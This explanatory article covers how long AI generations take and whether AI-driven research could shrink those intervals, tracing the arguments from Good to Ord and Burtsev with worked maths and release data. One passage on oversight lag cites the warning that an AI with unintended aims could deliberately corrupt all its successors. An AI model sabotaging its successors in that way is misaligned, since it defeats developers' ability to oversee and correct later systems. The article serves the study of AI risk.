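# The time between AI generations and the feedback between converging technologies

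## What an AI generation is and why the interval between generations matters

The time between AI generations is the interval from one artificial intelligence (AI) system to a clearly more capable successor. It matters because developers use each system to help make the next. If a better system shortens the work on its successor, the interval shrinks, and progress that once took years might take months. An older, broader claim is that advances in computing, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology speed one another up in a similar way.

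### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human engineer could, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he thought it more probable than not that the first would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

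The forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on the date. It does leave a gap, because Good's premises can be true however long a round of design takes. If each machine needs twenty years to produce its successor, ten rounds take two centuries, and people have two decades to study each machine before the next one appears. If each machine needs only a month, ten rounds take less than a year.

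The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it should create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He supported this with an analogy. Natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die, whereas people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran the same mental simulations at much higher speed would outpace people by a similar margin. Vinge said he would be surprised if such an intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

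The analogy covers the thinking involved in invention, but less clearly covers building and testing the result. Vinge himself described one way the process could stall, in which hardware progress levels off because nobody manages to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires.

The philosopher David Chalmers took the argument apart more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The chain then runs:

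1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers defined the time words loosely, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, although he thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps.

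Step 3 of Good's argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This could be false. Chalmers gave the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continues indefinitely, total intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point, so there is no explosion. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he leaned towards thinking they would not occur. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designs a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

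The proportionality thesis, even if true, does not justify the words "soon after". To support them, Chalmers added a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains, so the later steps will go faster than the first. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster processors in an ever-quicker cycle, an idea he credited to Ray Solomonoff's 1985 scenario of halving intervals. Neither explosion implies the other. Each generation could be more intelligent than its parent but take just as long to build, or longer, because the designs get harder. Machines could also get faster without becoming more intelligent. So evidence that AI helps build better AI does not show that the intervals are shrinking, which has to be measured separately.

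### How developers make a model, and how to time a generation

Today's AI systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands for other software. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run an enormous amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network predicts each next fragment of text well. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is hard to direct. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely. Testers then examine what the model can do and what it might do wrong, such as helping someone make a weapon. Finally, the company releases the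 model to customers. These stages overlap, and a company can further train the same base model several times before making a new one.

This makes the term "AI generation" slightly ambiguous. It means a new system clearly more capable than the one before it, but that system may be a new base model or a further-trained release of the old one, much as a car maker may release a new model or update an existing one. Someone who counts both kinds of release will find shorter intervals between generations than someone who counts only new base models, even if the pace of development is the same.

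A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the speaker plays that sound back louder, the microphone picks it up again, and the sound builds to a howl. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even in this loop, the volume rises in steps. If the microphone and speaker are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel between them before it can be amplified again.

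The length of one such step is the generation time, a term that Ord borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a family it is roughly the age at which parents have their children. In AI it is the time from having one system to having the improved successor that it helped to build. Ord lists several loops that AI could go round, and they differ a good deal in what has to happen along the way. An AI system could:

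- rewrite its own harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions;
- find better ways to fine-tune its own weights, the adjustable numbers inside it;
- make pretraining faster, or make it produce a more capable model;
- improve the designs of chips, or the tools and processes for making them.

AI has no single generation time. New instructions for a model can be ready in an afternoon, while a new way of making chips takes years and requires a factory. A forecast of "shorter cycles" therefore means little unless it specifies which cycle.

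Doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. It depends on both how long each cycle of growth takes and how much each cycle adds. Money doubles in a little over ten years at 7% interest a year, and also at about 3.4% every six months, even though interest is added twice as often in the second case. Doubling time equals the generation time, which is the length of one cycle, divided by the number of doublings per cycle. If a new AI generation takes a year and quadruples some score, the score's doubling time is six months. If later generations still take a year each but multiply the score by sixteen, the doubling time falls to three months, and people who look only at the doubling time may wrongly conclude that generations are arriving faster.

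The release interval is the time between two public releases. It can differ from the time between finished models because AI companies hold some of them back. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, completed training runs for three models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, and had released none of them by early November.

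The last term is bottleneck, which means an input that cannot be increased quickly and so caps the gain from increasing the others. For example, in a bakery with one oven, adding bakers soon stops increasing the amount of bread.

### Two disputed claims

One claim, about AI alone, is that as AI systems take over AI research, the time between generations will fall to months, and perhaps to weeks or less. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that the more of the work AI does, the faster it goes, because AI operates much more quickly than people. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of that year, and by 2027 at the latest. Some measurement also supports the claim. METR, a nonprofit that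 evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, The Indian Express reported.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more cautious. He told the Los Angeles Times that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models train and improve other models have so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

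Both sides accept that AI helps, but they disagree about how much it helps and which part of the cycle it shortens. I think the second disagreement matters more for the interval between generations.

Suppose a generation takes twelve months, and AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster. If thinking and coding take nine of those months, the next generation takes just under four months. If they take three, and the rest is spent on training runs, experiments and waiting for chips, the next generation takes more than nine months.

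The other claim is that several technologies speed each other up. Its proponents usually name nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC), and often add robotics. They describe a larger loop in which better computers help to design materials, drugs and robots, and better materials and robots help to make better computers, so each field advances faster than it would alone. Vinge suggested part of this idea in 1993, when he named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain. But he said the first three depended largely on computer hardware, which means one field was advancing the others. This becomes a feedback loop only if the other fields help computing enough in return. Computing already gets some help, since chip factories rely on robots and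 advanced materials. People disagree about how much it gets, and about how long each cycle takes when it has to pass through laboratories and factories.

### If successors arrive faster than people can test them

Outside checks on AI companies currently take months. Anthropic issued a report on the risks of its models in February 2026, and METR (2026) published a review of it on 8 May. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's later investigation of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. Such delays hardly matter when a new generation arrives every two years, but when three training runs finish between July and October, a reviewer who spends three months on one model may finish when the company is already working with the next model, or the one after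 that.

A company in this position can hold back each successor until the tests are done. That protects customers, but the company may already be using the untested model internally to write code for its replacement. The company can also release a model after only partial testing. Or it can test only every second or third generation, but then each tested system differs more from the last, so experience with the old one is a poorer guide to the new.

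Ord warns that larger jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harmful effects of moderately powerful systems. He also warns that a single AI system with aims its developers never intended could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and that a rival a few months behind the leader falls further behind in capability because the same few months now contain more progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the pace of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

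AI should speed up some of the testing as well, such as writing test questions or reading through thousands of a model's answers. OpenAI has argued that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, though it added that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace, the Los Angeles Times reported. AI seems less likely to speed up the deliberations of a company's board or a legislature, or the months it takes the public to find out what a new system does in ordinary use. For this reason, Ord mentions possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels. A monthly limit would also have to cover unreleased models, which outsiders can see only when a company gives them access.

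## The mathematics of shrinking intervals

A speed explosion would begin if researchers ran on the computers they were improving. When Solomonoff (1985) wrote *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in number, the cost would halve every two years, and the lower cost would allow still more artificial scientists.

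Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expressed the idea as a series of numbers in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology (Yudkowsky, 1996). He started from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and assumed a doubling time of two years. Artificial researchers as capable as people would take two years to double the speed of computers. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches 4, so computing power would pass every finite level within four years of machines matching human researchers.

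### How much the argument needs

Solomonoff's own calculation is less tidy, because his artificial scientists cost money. He assumed that their number grows with spending multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys, and that this computing power improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. Together these assumptions lead to what he called an "infinity point". If spending would buy a second research community in one year at the starting prices, the infinity point comes after 4.6 years. If it would take ten years, the infinity point comes after 11.1 years, and if it would take a hundred, after 21.5. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

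Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally because, he wrote, infinities in science usually mean that the equations stop holding near that point. His weakest assumption was that cost would keep falling steadily. The fall had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and beyond the inventions already in view, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that it would continue. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years of his middle case.

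In a later message, Yudkowsky (1998) also backed away from the series, calling it an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doublings forever. But he expected the real process to be faster, because machines would gain in intelligence as well as speed.

The economist Robin Hanson had raised a different objection in the 1996 exchange, that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that faster computers alone could outrun any task, however its difficulty grows. But this assumes that a doubling of speed always takes two years of research, which is the point in dispute. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, researchers who think twice as fast still need two years for each one, and speed never becomes infinite. If each takes one and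 a half times as much, the intervals run 2, 1.5, 1.1 years and so on, and add up to eight years, so speed still becomes infinite in a finite time.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) began with the generous assumption that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens when people and computers work together, though their progress looks like ordinary exponential growth for part of that time.

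Moravec then decided that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried a weaker rule, in which the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. To his surprise, the infinity remained. It disappeared only when he made total computing power proportional to knowledge, which left exponential growth.

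### One equation and three kinds of growth

Moravec's borderline cases belong to a family that forecasters of AI progress now often use:

rate of improvement = k × Aᵖ

Here A is some measure of capability, k sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly capability affects the rate of improvement. If p is 0, capability has no effect on the rate, and A rises in a straight line. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, so A grows exponentially. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples the rate.

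The effect on intervals is simple. Each doubling of A takes 2 to the power (1 − p) times as long as the doubling before it. If the first one takes two years, the rest follow:

| Growth exponent p | Length of successive doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | a straight line |
| ½ | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | exponential |
| 1½ | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | infinite after about 6.8 years |
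| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | infinite after 4 years |

Yudkowsky's series is the case p = 2. But Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 in this equation leads to infinity at a finite date. As p approaches 1, that date moves later but remains finite. If the first doubling takes two years, the date is about 30 years away at p = 1.1 and about 290 years away at p = 1.01.

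For AI that improves its own software, p depends on whether growth in the AI workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and p exceeds 1 when the returns parameter r exceeds 1. Solomonoff suspected that scale would help, arguing that a single large machine whose parts share everything they know should produce far more science than the same computing power split among separate minds.

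An equation for runaway growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, can be useful even if such growth is physically impossible. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who used equations of this kind in 1993 to model population and economic growth over a million years. Population growth sped up for most of that time, then slowed in the late twentieth century. Similarly, an equation with p above 1 could describe AI well for several years, and over an enormous range of capability, before a factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

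Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In Moravec's example, the growth rate of A is A multiplied by 1 plus its own logarithm, which rises very slowly. Starting from 1, A reaches about 6 after one unit of time, about 600 after two and about 190 million after three, yet it is finite at every date. Ord suggests that this rule might arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If the logarithmic factor is squared, A reaches infinity in a finite time. Among smooth equations, growth like Moravec's occupies a narrow range between exponential and runaway growth, and any extra difficulty in finding ideas could push AI out of that range.

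### Progress in rounds

Ord objects mainly to the smoothness of the equation above, in which every tiny gain immediately starts to produce further gains. In practice, a developer has to finish a better system before anyone can use it for research, so progress comes in rounds.

If each round takes exactly one year, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability at that date is finite, however large those amounts are. Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds the square of the current value. A is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three, more than 3 million after four, and about 10 trillion after five. The smooth equation with the same rule and starting value reaches infinity after six months.

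The same reasoning applies if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, because the process can then go no faster than one that runs at the minimum from the start. So runaway growth requires generation times to fall towards zero, and to do so fast enough.

If the nth round takes 1/n years, the first five intervals are 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The intervals shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no date by which every round has finished. Ten rounds take about 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5, and a million take 14.4. If the nth round instead takes 1/2ⁿ years, the intervals are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many rounds take one year in total.

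The intervals must have a finite sum, a requirement Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up without limit, which is much easier to achieve. Adding the same small amount every round is enough, and so is adding 1 in the first round, ½ in the next, then ⅓, and so on. Growth runs away if and only if both conditions hold, so even enormous gains cannot make up for intervals that shrink too slowly.

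The result is exact, but it classifies processes by their behaviour in the limit, which can be a poor guide to their early behaviour. Ord gives two examples. In the first, the nth interval is 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the second, the nth interval is 1 divided by n to the power 1.01 and the nth round adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process reaches infinity in a finite time. If its first interval is a year, though, that takes about a century, and after the first million rounds, which take about thirteen and a half years, A has risen by only about 14. Long before then, the first process would have passed any number one could write out. Ord's theorem does establish that the question to ask about an accelerating AI industry is how short a round can get.

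### A floor under the interval

It seems very unlikely that any developer could make the generation time arbitrarily short. Even if AI does all the research and each model speeds up the training of the next, Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum and stay there.

Take a loop whose rounds last 24 months, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, and suppose that no later round can take less than a month. Capability starts at 1 and doubles every round:

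| Round | Length in months | Finished in month | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 42 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 47.5 | 64 |
| 7 | 1 | 48.5 | 128 |
| 17 | 1 | 58.5 | 131,072 |

Without the floor, this is Yudkowsky's series, and capability becomes infinite in month 48. With the floor, capability is 64 in month 48 and doubles every month from then on. Growth is then exponential again, but capability rises 4,096-fold a year, compared with about 41% a year at the starting rate.

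The minimum length of a round now matters more than anything that happened while rounds were getting shorter. If rounds could never take less than six months, capability would only quadruple each year. The gain per round matters too. If each round had added a fixed amount instead of doubling the total, capability would have grown steeply but linearly once rounds reached their minimum length.

Ord thinks a sequence of this kind is plausible for AI: exponential growth at human speed, a period of acceleration as AI takes over the research, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. The limits of silicon chips, current algorithms or available training data could cause the plateau well before AI reaches any limit on intelligence itself. Chalmers accepted that known physics rules out endless doubling but thought it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limits.

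### Burtsev's reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reaches a similar limit in a different way, by modelling what happens to a small head start. Suppose a laboratory finds a training trick that makes its model slightly better than it would otherwise have been. The better model makes later research more productive, but the next advance is also harder because the easier discoveries have already been made. Burtsev's reproduction number R compares these two effects. The head start grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

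For example, an advance could make later research 6% more productive, but failed tests, human review and waits for computers might halve that gain to 3%. If the advance also makes further progress 2% harder, R is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5.

The added difficulty is there at once, but the gain in productivity arrives only after a delay, once the developer has trained a successor, tested it and put it to work. The growth rate of the head start, g, is the solution of

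g + h = h × R × e^(−g × delay)

where h is the rate at which ongoing progress makes research harder. More staff, money and chips speed up progress and so raise h. When h is very large, the single g on the left hardly matters, and the equation holds only if R × e^(−g × delay) equals 1. The head start then multiplies by R once per delay, which gives a ceiling on the growth rate of ln(R) ÷ delay, where ln is the natural logarithm.

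With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the head start's growth rate is at most about 6.8% a month, so the head start takes at least about 10 months to double. Cutting the delay to two months lowers that minimum to about 3.4 months. If the delay stayed at six months, R would have to rise to about 3.4 to have the same effect.

Extra resources help a great deal at first and then very little. If R stays at 1.5 and the delay at six months, the head start doubles in about 40 months when h is 5% a month. Raising h tenfold cuts this to about 13.5 months, but another tenfold increase cuts it only to 10.6.

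These figures describe a small lead over an expected path, and total capability can behave differently. An R above 1 today does not mean growth without end, because R falls as research gets harder. In Burtsev's reference case, difficulty rises as AI approaches the limit of a given research approach. If R starts at 1.5 and the feedback from AI stays equally strong, R drops to 1 a third of the way to that limit, and self-amplification stops unless someone finds a new approach that moves the limit. (Burtsev also extends the model to laboratories that learn from each other.)

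### What a few rounds of data can show

In the worked example, an observer in month 46.5 has seen five intervals, each exactly half as long as the last. The measurements are perfect, yet they fit both a process that becomes infinite six weeks later and one that settles down to a doubling every month. No finite number of observations can show whether a series of intervals has a finite sum, because the sum depends on all the intervals still to come.

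A rising growth rate does not guarantee that a quantity will become infinite in finite time either. Ord gives the example of a capability score that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, both the rate and the score stay finite in every month. Anyone who assumes the power equation would instead conclude from the same three months that p is above 1 and that the score will become infinite in finite time.

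Small measurement errors make the problem worse near the borderline. Over ten years, a p of 0.99 and a p of 1.01 produce almost the same curve, and no existing test of AI is precise enough to tell them apart. Only the curve with a p of 1.01 eventually runs away, but that would take 290 years, so this uncertainty hardly matters to anyone planning for the next decade. The practical difficulty is greater when growth is already fast, because a floor or a ceiling could then be very near or a long way off.

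Rapid progress can also come from outside the feedback loop. A company that buys ten times as many chips may improve its models quickly even if R is below 1, and Burtsev points out that an R above 1 may at first cause too little acceleration to notice. He would therefore measure how much each AI improvement adds to later research and how quickly that research gets harder. Ord regards a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

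All of this depends on what A measures. In chess, A could be a program's Elo rating or its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, observed that chess programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially too, so p is 0 if A is the Elo rating and 1 if A is the odds. The centre took the ratings as a sign that exponential inputs had brought only linear improvement, which holds on the Elo scale but not for the odds.

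The choice of scale matters less for runaway growth, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a given date, so does its logarithm. Runaway growth can still be an illusion if the measure has no upper limit but the ability behind it does. If an AI system goes from making a mistake once every 100 hours on average to once every 1,000 hours and then to never, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while the share of error-free hours rises from about 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks one popular measure, METR's time horizon, is vulnerable to this problem. It measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of tasks METR uses, but it might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas.

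A process can also be dangerous without running away. Ord asks what would happen if AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again. The shape of the curve would not change, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. Solomonoff imagined a hundredfold increase, and asked his readers to picture relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year. Even with Ord's tenfold increase, a generation that used to take two years would take about ten weeks, slightly less time than METR spent investigating Anthropic's research.

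## How long one AI development cycle takes

A ten-week generation is possible only if every step fits into ten weeks, but training a leading model has recently taken about three months by itself, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought. Companies publish few other durations, so the estimates for several steps are only rough ranges.

### The steps in order

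A cycle begins with researchers testing an idea on a small model before using it in a large training run. AI has already reduced the time spent coding. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a piece of code. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup by April 2026, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, although it acknowledges that counting lines of code overstates the gain.

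Choosing an experiment is harder to speed up than coding it, because models still have much poorer judgement than people about which problems are worth solving. Faster coding also doesn't shorten training, so an experiment that trains a small model for five days still takes at least five days. One experiment can take anything from hours to weeks.

Data preparation runs alongside the experiments. Engineers collect text, remove duplicates and poor material, and write the tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. Many copies of a model can share this work, so more AI labour should shorten it a great deal, except when the data must come from the outside world. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two such cases, self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers must wait for these systems to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failures,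 and people may not want to be the test subjects. A coding model needs less of this data because a computer can often check a program in seconds.

Pretraining comes next, and for a new base model it probably takes up most of Forethought's three months. AI labour can find methods that reach the same result with less calculation, though it cannot make a given chip calculate faster. A developer may prefer to use the saved calculation to train a better model instead of shortening the run.

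Reinforcement learning and other further training usually take much less time. Forethought's range for such work runs from days to months. The first models that developers trained to reason at length needed only about 1% more computing than their base models. But the step gets longer as the tasks get longer, because a model must finish an attempt before a grader can score it. If an attempt takes eight hours and the training needs a hundred rounds in sequence, the run lasts at least 33 days, however many chips the developer has. AI can write the tasks and grade the answers without removing this wait. (Developers can reduce it by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish.)

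Testing has taken anywhere from weeks to months. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The duration depends mostly on how much evidence the company wants, and AI can produce some of that evidence. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its chat website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them, HotHardware reported. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs, so AI review can catch errors that people miss as well as save time.

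Security work protects the model's weights from theft and the company's computers from attack. Anthropic set aside at least six weeks for security and alignment work in late 2026, and said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). AI is already good at finding such flaws, so more AI labour should shorten the search, but someone still has to decide when the system is secure enough.

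A company can release a model as soon as training ends or months later. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the technology blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it, so release is not strictly part of the feedback loop. The loop closes when researchers start using the new model to build the next one, which they can do the day training ends unless the company decides otherwise.

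AI may shorten some parts of a cycle more than others. Suppose that experiments and data work take two months, pretraining three, reinforcement learning one, and testing and security work one and a half, for a total of seven and a half months. If AI makes the experiments and data work ten times faster and halves the time for testing and security, but doesn't speed up the training runs, the cycle still takes about five months, and pretraining is 60% of it. A release that further trains an existing base model skips pretraining, so under the same assumptions its cycle falls from four and a half months to about two.

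### Why training runs last months

*The Longest Training Run* (2022), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that training runs longer than 14 to 15 months would lose out to runs that started later. It argued that a developer that trained a model for three years on its existing chips would be using old methods, and probably old chips, by the time it finished, so a rival that started two years later could overtake it.

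Suppose a developer needs a finished model in twelve months and can't change its chips or methods once a training run starts. Waiting to start leaves less time to train, but better chips and methods make each month of training achieve more. The table gives the total amount of training as the number of months it would take with today's chips and methods.

| Run starts in month | Length of run in months | Total if chips and methods double in effectiveness every six months | Total if they double every three months |
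|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 12.7 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 4 | 10.1 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 3 | 8.5 | 24 |
| 11 | 1 | 3.6 | 12.7 |

If the run lasts L months, the deadline is T months away and effectiveness doubles every d months, the total is L × 2^((T − L)/d). This is largest when L = d / ln 2, or about 1.44d. The best run therefore lasts 8.7 months in the third column and 4.3 months in the fourth.

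Forethought estimated in 2025 that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) had recently been doubling about every three months. Some of that growth may have come from longer training runs, which this calculation should exclude, so the best length for a training run could be more than the calculated 4.3 months. Even so, 4.3 months is close to the three months that Forethought gives for training a model.

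The best run length falls in proportion to the doubling time. If AI researchers made chips and methods improve twice as fast, developers would want runs half as long, even though no chip in a given run worked any faster. Developers can also go shorter than the best length with only a modest loss, because a run of half that length still gives 82% of the maximum total. Very short runs lose more. In the fourth column, a one-month run gives only half as much training as a four-month run, and the developer would have to set up, check and test each new model separately.

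So the three months are partly a choice, because a company could shorten the cycle by accepting a smaller improvement in each generation.

### GPT numbers, capability scores and unreleased models

OpenAI's numbered GPT models give the longest series of release intervals. The dates below are when OpenAI first presented each model to the public, and the intervals are in calendar months.

| Model | Date | Months since the previous model |
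|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | – |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 13 |

The intervals lengthened up to GPT-4 and then shortened. The early lengthening depends on which release date is used for GPT-2, because OpenAI at first considered the full model too dangerous to release and published it only in November 2019. With that date, the first two intervals become 17 and 6 months. The interval before GPT-4 is the longest with either date.

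The later shortening depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. Earlier version numbers had led people to expect a bigger model that had used much more computing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, GPT-5 was not significantly bigger than its predecessors, and OpenAI's earlier naming pattern would have given it a name more like GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already used that name for a very large model in February 2025. If that model replaces GPT-5 in the table, the last two intervals are 23 and 19 months. Transformer suggested that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, released in April 2025, which would make the intervals 25 and 17 months. The intervals shorten in every version, but the fall from 29 months to 13 is mostly a result of which model got the name.

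The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many standard tests into a single score, does not depend on model names. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give top scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. o1 came 21 months after GPT-4 and scored about 17 points higher, GPT-5 came 8 months after o1 and scored about 8 points higher, and Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored about 17 points higher. GPT-5's shorter interval and smaller gain fit Transformer's view of it as a refinement. Other models took the lead between these four, so counting every new leader would give shorter intervals and smaller gains.

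Products can appear much faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, seven weeks later on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company can develop several models side by side and release them one after another, so these dates don't show that Google can build a new generation in under two weeks.

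The three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's investigation finished training in July (Model 2), August–September (Model 3) and September–October 2026 (Model 4). Here too, the gaps between these dates may be shorter than the time each model took to develop, because Anthropic may have trained several models at the same time or trained one base model further. METR's codenames do not indicate which. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic does not use these names internally, so outsiders cannot match them to products either.

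If each of these models took three months to train, Model 4's training began in June or July, when Model 2 was barely finished. Model 2 could then have done little to help plan that run, though it could have helped with the later stages. The generation time would have been several months even though a new model appeared about every month.

Unreleased models also change the apparent pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, at Mythos, but that this interpretation no longer fits once unreleased models are included.

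The most useful date for studying feedback between generations would be the day researchers first used each model in their work, but none of these series includes it. Release dates can fall months after that day, completion dates may mix new base models with further-trained ones, and a new leader on the ECI can come from a company that had nothing to do with the previous leader.

### Waiting by choice

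Some of the delay between generations is voluntary. In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause, but in 2026 two of them began introducing shorter waits of their own.

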